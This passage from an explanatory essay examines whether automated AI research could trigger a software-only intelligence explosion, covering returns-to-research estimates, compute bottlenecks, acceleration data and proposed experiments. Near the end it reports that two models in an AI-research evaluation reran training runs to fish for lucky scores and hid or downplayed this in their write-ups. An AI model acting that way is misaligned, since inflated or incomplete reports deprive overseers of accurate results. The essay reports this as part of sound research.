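This quantity is above one exactly when (1 − s) · g_A / g_E is above one, which is the same condition as in the Cobb-Douglas case. If experiments need less compute, the slowdown is milder, but the same estimates still imply a slowdown.

One objection to Davidson's reply is that labs need experiments near the frontier. Better software also improves frontier models, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, efficiency cancels because it multiplies both research compute and training compute. Davidson answers that this reasoning implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed, which it has not. Frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago.

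That answer depends on adding up experiments worldwide. An individual lab that raised its spending on research and training together could have kept running the same number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson thinks labs have increased the size of their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he is not confident. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio between the two, so their data cannot show whether he is right.

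**Smaller experiments.** Researchers may not need to work near the frontier if small runs predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues note that scaling laws already allow some extrapolation from very small models, and that more research might improve it. But a fixed ability to extrapolate brings only a one-time gain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, x affects whether growth explodes only if x keeps rising as software improves.

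There is also evidence that small training runs give misleading results. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training on human feedback and training to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, although both became very important later. A lab that tested ideas only on small models might have discarded them.

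**Better experiments.** More and better researchers could also waste less compute by choosing more promising ideas, designing more informative tests, stopping failing runs early and optimising the code that runs them. Davidson notes that a washing-machine factory could not make many of these savings, which is another reason to expect a higher σ in AI research. A sceptic can accept this and reply that the savings eventually run out. Once every experiment is as well designed as it can be, the lab still needs more of them for each new improvement, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Better experiments therefore raise the ceiling by an unknown amount but do not remove it.

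Davidson adds that AI could improve by several routes, including better scaffolding and training on data that models produce. The CES function makes progress depend on the scarcest input, but a lab can choose whichever route needs the least compute. The objection fails if even one such route can carry progress a long way without the others.

In response to Davidson's article, a reader pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people at the frontier had grown by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the only scarce input long ago, and labs should have lost interest in buying more chips. Instead, they have kept increasing their spending on compute. Davidson found this a fairly compelling argument against the simple CES model.

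The argument has two weaknesses. First, compute also became far cheaper relative to labour over the same period, so labs would have changed their mix substantially even if the inputs were moderate complements. Second, if the true input is near-frontier experiments, it has not grown by orders of magnitude and may have shrunk. Davidson suggests that labour, adjusted for duplication and falling average quality, grew only about tenfold relative to those experiments over the past decade. Even a ρ of −0.4 would then have made experiments scarcer without making extra researchers useless, which is roughly what labs report.

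A thought experiment about a weaker lab also bears on this version. The lab has OpenAI's chips, but its researchers think ten times more slowly and its best employee is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Under strong complementarity, this lab would have more compute than it could use, so extra chips would be nearly worthless to it. Davidson doubts that, since even weak researchers could use more compute to search automatically through many designs. It would also be a coincidence if research stopped benefiting from better labour at just the level human researchers have reached. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one.

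Compute has a large effect even within Davidson's preferred range for ρ. By the CES formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0, although Davidson describes the difference between these values as small until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. Taking all the arguments together, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. The Epoch AI essay puts more weight on the bottleneck but gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance, which is within Davidson's range.

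### When larger training runs produce the efficiency gains

The Cobb-Douglas correction accounts for the compute that researchers use to test ideas. It does not address the Epoch AI essay's objection about final training runs, which is that if the main innovations work better at larger scales, estimates of r attribute gains from bigger runs to researchers. According to the essay, no existing model of a software intelligence explosion accounts for this.

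To correct for it, we would split the growth of software efficiency into a part due to new ideas and a part due to larger runs, then use only the first to calculate r. One possible figure for the second part is the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues' unchanging Transformer gained on the LSTM, a log growth rate of 0.49. Subtracting it and then applying the Cobb-Douglas correction with OpenAI's inputs gives:

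| Software growth | Log growth | After removing 0.49 | r | Corrected for fixed experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 10 times a year | 2.30 | 1.81 | 1.6 | 0.52 |

The subtraction is probably too large for recent years, when training compute grew little, and it depends on the LSTM baseline. It would also be wrong to remove every gain that depends on scale, because inventing the Transformer took research. A lab with a fixed stock of chips already trains at a large scale, so it could get the full benefit of an equally good successor as soon as its AI researchers found one. They could also find many smaller improvements that work equally well at every scale. In his essay, Anson Ho suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found such innovations already, but he concedes that a very large number of very capable AI researchers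 might succeed.

Better data may also allow progress to continue with a fixed supply of compute. If the recent gains came from cleaner text, synthetic examples and better reinforcement learning environments, they did not depend on larger training runs in the same way, and AI researchers could keep producing them with the same chips. Ho thinks data explain the past year's progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do. But better data may help large models less than small ones.

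Progress through data also has its own constraints. Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that evidence that data is important could make them think a software intelligence explosion is less likely. This only partly conflicts with the later essay, because gains from data can avoid the limit on training compute even if the data is slow to obtain. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks, although every attempt uses compute. Chan and colleagues expect the same method to work for much of AI research, where agents can quickly test a change and measure its effect. In fields such as biology, they think progress may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world feedback.

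## Why the ranges include one, and how to test an estimate

Every estimate of r divides one uncertain growth rate by another. To see how much of the uncertainty comes from software growth alone, keep the growth of research effort at OpenAI's rate of 1.15 a year. The 2024 language-model study found that training efficiency doubled about every 5 to 14 months. A doubling time of D months is a log growth rate of 12 · ln 2 / D, so:

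- at 14 months, r = 0.59 / 1.15 = 0.5
- at 5 months, r = 1.66 / 1.15 = 1.4

Epoch AI's more recent range for efficiency gains across all training, a factor of 2 to 50 a year, gives an r of 0.6 to 3.4. With a compute share of two thirds, the correction for fixed compute divides this by three and leaves 0.2 to 1.1.

### Which errors matter most

These ranges treat effort growth and the compute share as exact. The next table starts from tenfold software growth, effort growing at 1.15 and a compute share of two thirds, which give an r of 2.0 and a corrected value of 0.67. It varies one quantity at a time, then all three together. The range for effort growth is slightly wider than the spread of values across labs and assumptions. The compute shares run from Greenblatt's guess to Ho and Whitfill's more careful calculation.

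| What varies | Range | r | Corrected for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software growth | 2 to 50 times a year | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Log growth of research effort | 1.6 down to 0.8 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Compute share | 0.75 down to 0.40 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 0.48 to 1.3 |
| All three | as above | 0.6 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 1.7 |

The range in the last row comes from adding the squares of the three errors on a logarithmic scale, so it is narrower than a range that combines all the worst cases. This method assumes that the errors are independent and that each error's range is about equally likely to contain the truth.

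Software growth is the largest source of error in the uncorrected r. After the correction, it still accounts for almost 90% of the squared error below the central value. Above the central value, the compute share accounts for slightly more than half of the squared error, because a share of 0.40 leaves 60% of r instead of 33%. More accurate staff counts would hardly narrow the range.

Better benchmarks would not narrow the range much either, because most of the uncertainty comes from dividing progress between software and training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so they know the overall pace to within about a fifth. For software growth estimated from the same data, Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50 times a year across model families.

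The errors may also be correlated. If AI tools have sped up software progress, they have added research effort that headcounts don't measure. Fast software growth would then go with fast effort growth, and the true range for r would be narrower than the one in the table.

### Why the ratio comes out near one

Software efficiency and research effort both grow a few-fold a year, and growth factors of that size have similar logarithms. Any two quantities that grow between 2 and 10 times a year have log growth rates between 0.69 and 2.30, so the ratio of those rates must lie between 0.3 and 3.3, even if neither quantity affects the other. For example, Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue grows 3 to 4 times a year. Dividing revenue's log growth rate by that of OpenAI's research effort gives 0.96 to 1.2, but this ratio doesn't measure returns to research.

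Labs may also hire more people and buy more chips because their models have improved, in which case the growth of effort is partly a result of the growth of software. Economists call this endogeneity, and it could keep the two growth rates close together whatever the value of r.

An estimate of r can rule out a value of one only if its error is smaller than its distance from one. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 would need an error below about 4%. The estimate of 2.0, based on tenfold software growth, would need an error of less than a factor of two, but software growth alone could be low enough to reduce r by more than a factor of three.

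The corrections to r are also large, and they have opposite effects. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 2.9 to account for greater capability and post-training, while the Cobb-Douglas correction for fixed compute divides it by three. Starting from 0.96, applying only the upward adjustments gives 2.8, applying only the compute correction gives 0.32, and applying both gives 0.93.

An interval that includes one is not evidence that r equals one. It may simply be wide, and worse data would make it wider. Davidson and Houlden's distribution puts 58% of the probability above one, but only about 9% between 0.9 and 1.1. Most of it lies where progress would clearly speed up or slow down. If λ is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before when r is 0.5, and about 30% less time when r is 2. It would therefore be a mistake to read "r is around one" as a forecast of steady exponential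 growth.

### Errors in the data and doubts about the model

The interval of 5 to 14 months describes statistical error. It would narrow if researchers had more models to study and labs published their training compute. The interval also assumes that the equation used to calculate it is right, and more data of the same kind would not remove doubts about the equation.

A single average trend can't test the equation. Ho and Whitfill have one growth rate for software and one for effort, and some value of r will always reproduce that pair, just as some straight line always passes through two points. Testing whether the same r still works would take at least a second period with different growth rates. Stockfish has a long enough record that Erdil and colleagues could fit the whole law, and their estimate of r fell from 2.4 to 0.83.

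The range of 0.2 to 1.7 also depends on the Cobb-Douglas function. Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of how readily labour replaces compute. One implies that no correction is needed in the long run, and the other that research soon reaches a limit. The error calculation covers neither case, because each requires a different formula, not just a different number in the same one.

Any past relationship may also fail to hold after automation. OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, or roughly 12 over three years, between three and four doublings. Automation could increase research labour a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in far less time. The data include no increase this large or fast, so they cannot show whether returns would stay the same.

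Because the Jones law sets no limit on parallel work, Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative proposed by the economist Phil Trammell. It combines effort with the current level of software in a CES function that treats the two as complements, so a huge team gains little from growing further until the software improves. This seems more realistic, but it adds parameters, and a single growth rate is already too little data to estimate the simpler law.

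### Did progress speed up when research effort did?

If r is constant, a lasting increase in the growth rate of effort should eventually raise the growth rate of software by the same proportion. Spending on AI surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so software progress should have accelerated. Checking whether the two growth rates changed in the same proportion would test the assumption that r is constant. An acceleration would not show that r is above one, because doubling the growth rate of effort would double the growth rate of software even with an r of 0.5.

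Software growth should also take time to respond. Under the Jones law, once software growth is near its new level, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of λ · g_E. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and effort growing at a rate of 1.15 per year, the gap halves about once a year.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the growth rate changing in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. In later data, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

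Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then repeated the test with more data. On the capabilities index, the METR time horizon and a combined mathematics index, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

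The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models unusual machine-learning problems, which arguably makes it the closest of the four to AI research. But models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may not suit how labs have been training them. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may have sped up less.

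The change looks too large for a constant r to explain easily. Suppose that half of the earlier 6 points a year came from software and half from growing training compute. If compute kept adding 3 points, software must have supplied the other 11 of the later 14, so its growth rate rose about 3.7 times. With a constant r, the growth rate of effort must have risen by the same factor. That rate was about 1.15 afterwards, so it would have been only 0.31 before, or 37% a year. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with a roughly million-fold increase in training compute over about a decade, unless research compute grew far more slowly than the compute used in training runs.

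The timing also suggests that the change came from a new method rather than more effort. A gradual response to effort would look like a curve, but the best fit was a jump followed by a steeper straight line. Training models to reason was a single discovery that opened up a new kind of work. An r calculated over a few years can depend heavily on whether the period includes such a discovery.

In late 2026, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of notes. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist argues that if AI tools had started to compound progress, the frontier might have sped up twice, to about four times its original pace, but each lab sped up only once. nostalgebraist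 suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later, whereas METR attributes perhaps 80% of it to AI assistance. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the acceleration provides little evidence about feedback.

Newer results may help decide between them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend at 14 points a year from September 2024 gives about 167 in November 2026, so the model was roughly six months ahead. A second lasting acceleration at the frontier would be harder to explain by reasoning training alone. But one model does not establish a trend, and Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, which makes comparisons with earlier scores harder.

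However, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change of pace in any of seven public series of algorithm improvements as of August 2026. The series included the Stockfish chess engine, two contests to train a small model as fast as possible, and the Gurobi software for optimisation problems. Gurobi's yearly speed gains from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, and Stockfish kept gaining around 50 rating points a year. Over the same period, people found software vulnerabilities much faster than before, and mathematical discovery probably accelerated too.

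METR calls the lack of acceleration in optimisation a puzzle, because researchers had reported AI systems beating previous records on several such problems. Labs may be making similar discoveries without publishing them, or people may have spent much more on AI to find vulnerabilities. The seven series are also a poor match for the surge in lab inputs, because volunteers and small companies do much of the work on them.

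### Why labour and compute are hard to separate

Even a clear acceleration in software would not settle what happens on a fixed stock of chips. Labs added researchers and compute at the same time, so the record does not show which of them produced the progress. Take threefold software growth, with OpenAI's compute growing at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85:

- If only labour matters, the compute share is zero and r is 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.3. Fixing compute changes nothing, so progress accelerates.
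- If only compute matters, the compute share is one and r is 1.1 / 1.3 = 0.85. With compute fixed, effort cannot grow and the corrected value is zero.

Both versions fit the same growth rates exactly, so more years of data would not distinguish them if the two inputs kept growing at those rates. To tell the versions apart, researchers need cases in which one input grew much faster than usual while the other did not.

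The same problem arises inside a lab. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has risen since tracking began in January 2025 and reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its staff used its coding agent, Codex, more over the same period, but they also had more compute. Better tools would count as extra labour, but extra chips would not be available once research was automated on fixed hardware.

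### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead. One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much software progress they make. Random assignment would prevent better researchers from systematically getting bigger budgets.

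Under the Cobb-Douglas function and the Jones law, doubling a team's compute multiplies its pace of progress by 2^(sλ), where s is the compute share. With λ at 0.6, progress would be 32% faster if s is 0.67 and 18% faster if s is 0.40. The experiment would need many teams to detect that difference, because some projects succeed and others fail for reasons unrelated to their budgets. It would measure only the product of s and λ. Varying team size as well would give (1 − s)λ, and the two results would determine s and λ separately.

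Small budget changes would provide little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour. A more informative experiment could cut some teams' compute to a tenth or a hundredth, which would make labour abundant relative to compute without hiring anyone. If progress nearly stopped, that would be evidence that compute is a bottleneck. The teams would need time to adapt, because researchers who suddenly lose most of their chips may do worse at first than those who have learned to work with fewer.

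Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. Researchers studying published models cannot control which data or methods a developer used, but in an experiment they can change one and hold the other constant. Patel and Han have since run such experiments with small models and found that data mattered more than algorithms. It is unclear what this implies for r, because AI systems might themselves improve the data.

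A third proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, that would ease the compute bottleneck. The decisive test requires a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question, and also suggest using existing records to check whether most advances come from the labs with the most compute or repeatedly from the same few researchers.

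### Observations that would favour acceleration

Other evidence will become available without an experiment. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, published in January 2026, lists observations that would make accelerating progress through software alone seem more likely, and how much weight each deserves. The table compares the main ones with what we know in late 2026.

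| Observation | Weight | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its limits | Strong | Too early to test, because new computing capacity is still growing about 2.5 times a year |
| Studies that separate labour from compute find compounding gains | Strong | Whitfill and Wu's two estimates point in opposite directions |
| Groups with little compute keep making large contributions | Strong | Hard to judge, because leading labs may already have made the same discoveries in secret |
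| Methods developed in small experiments work in large ones | Strong | Mixed, with some gains similar at every scale and others disappearing in large models |
| Labs with less compute keep up through talent | Medium | Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and set a new record on the capabilities index in November 2026 |
| AI coding tools greatly raise productivity | Weak | Large gains reported, but estimates differ several-fold |

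Continued acceleration during a chip shortage would be especially informative because it comes close to the situation that r describes. It would separate the effects of labour and compute, which the OpenAI figures cannot do. But the share of compute that the lab devotes to research would have to stay constant. Otherwise, the lab could move chips from customers to experiments and make progress look independent of compute.

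Anthropic's results are weaker evidence than they look, since its compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Coding tools get little weight in the list because research taste, or judgement about which ideas are worth trying, may be the scarcest skill once AI does the coding. Evidence about diminishing returns also gets little weight, because steady progress over the next few years would reveal little about how hard it will be to find ideas that nobody has yet looked for. A new advance as large as the Transformer, or proof that the brain uses much more efficient learning algorithms, would suggest that more remains to be found.

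A commenter on the list argued that none of these observations of human research would be very informative, because runaway progress would depend on a mental ability that AI systems could increase but people barely can, such as learning far more from each experiment. On this view, measuring research before AI can scale that ability would be like predicting the spread of COVID-19 from data collected before the virus existed. The list's author replied that AI researchers may at first resemble a large human workforce, partly because people will still manage them, so compounding is less likely to begin if today's returns are too low. The reply is an argument for using r in the early stage of automation, but it gives little reason to trust the same value much later.

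The author expects some evidence within a year of writing and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Competing companies may keep the most useful results private, and existing transparency laws mostly do not require them to publish those results.

### Can AI do the work of a researcher?

All the estimates assume that after automation AI systems will supply the research labour that people supply now. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) examined this assumption directly with a test called InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers described in a recent paper the model has never seen.

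The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access. Each model had to try to beat a strong existing method by coming up with ideas, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the gain from SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier techniques. The figure falls to 15% when we count only permitted changes and compare results after similar training times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

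Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. A lab that used such agents would need people to check everything the agents reported, so its useful research labour would depend partly on how many people it had.

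Newer models took the same test, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Since these models probably already knew the idea, their results suggest that they still had difficulty implementing it.

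This is evidence against counting a copy of a mid-2026 model as a full researcher. A low score means that the equation for full automation did not yet apply. It does not give a new value of r, which concerns the returns to research effort, not whether AI can yet supply that effort. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains the consequence with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did half of the work a hundred times faster and people did the rest at the old pace, research as a whole would be less than twice as fast.

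Agents do better when the goal is to improve a single number. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The changes that worked were refinements to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. This is part of AI research, but the agents were given the problem and the measure of success.

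InnovationEval may also understate what the models can do compared with people. Owen and Bye chose a human project that had succeeded, but many human attempts produce no useful method. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same task, budget and starting code, and count their failures. The published result covers only one innovation, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

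They plan to expand and repeat the test. Each round will need a paper too new to be in the models' training data. If later rounds also gave agents and human teams a range of GPU budgets, the results could show how much AI labour is worth and how strongly both groups depend on compute.
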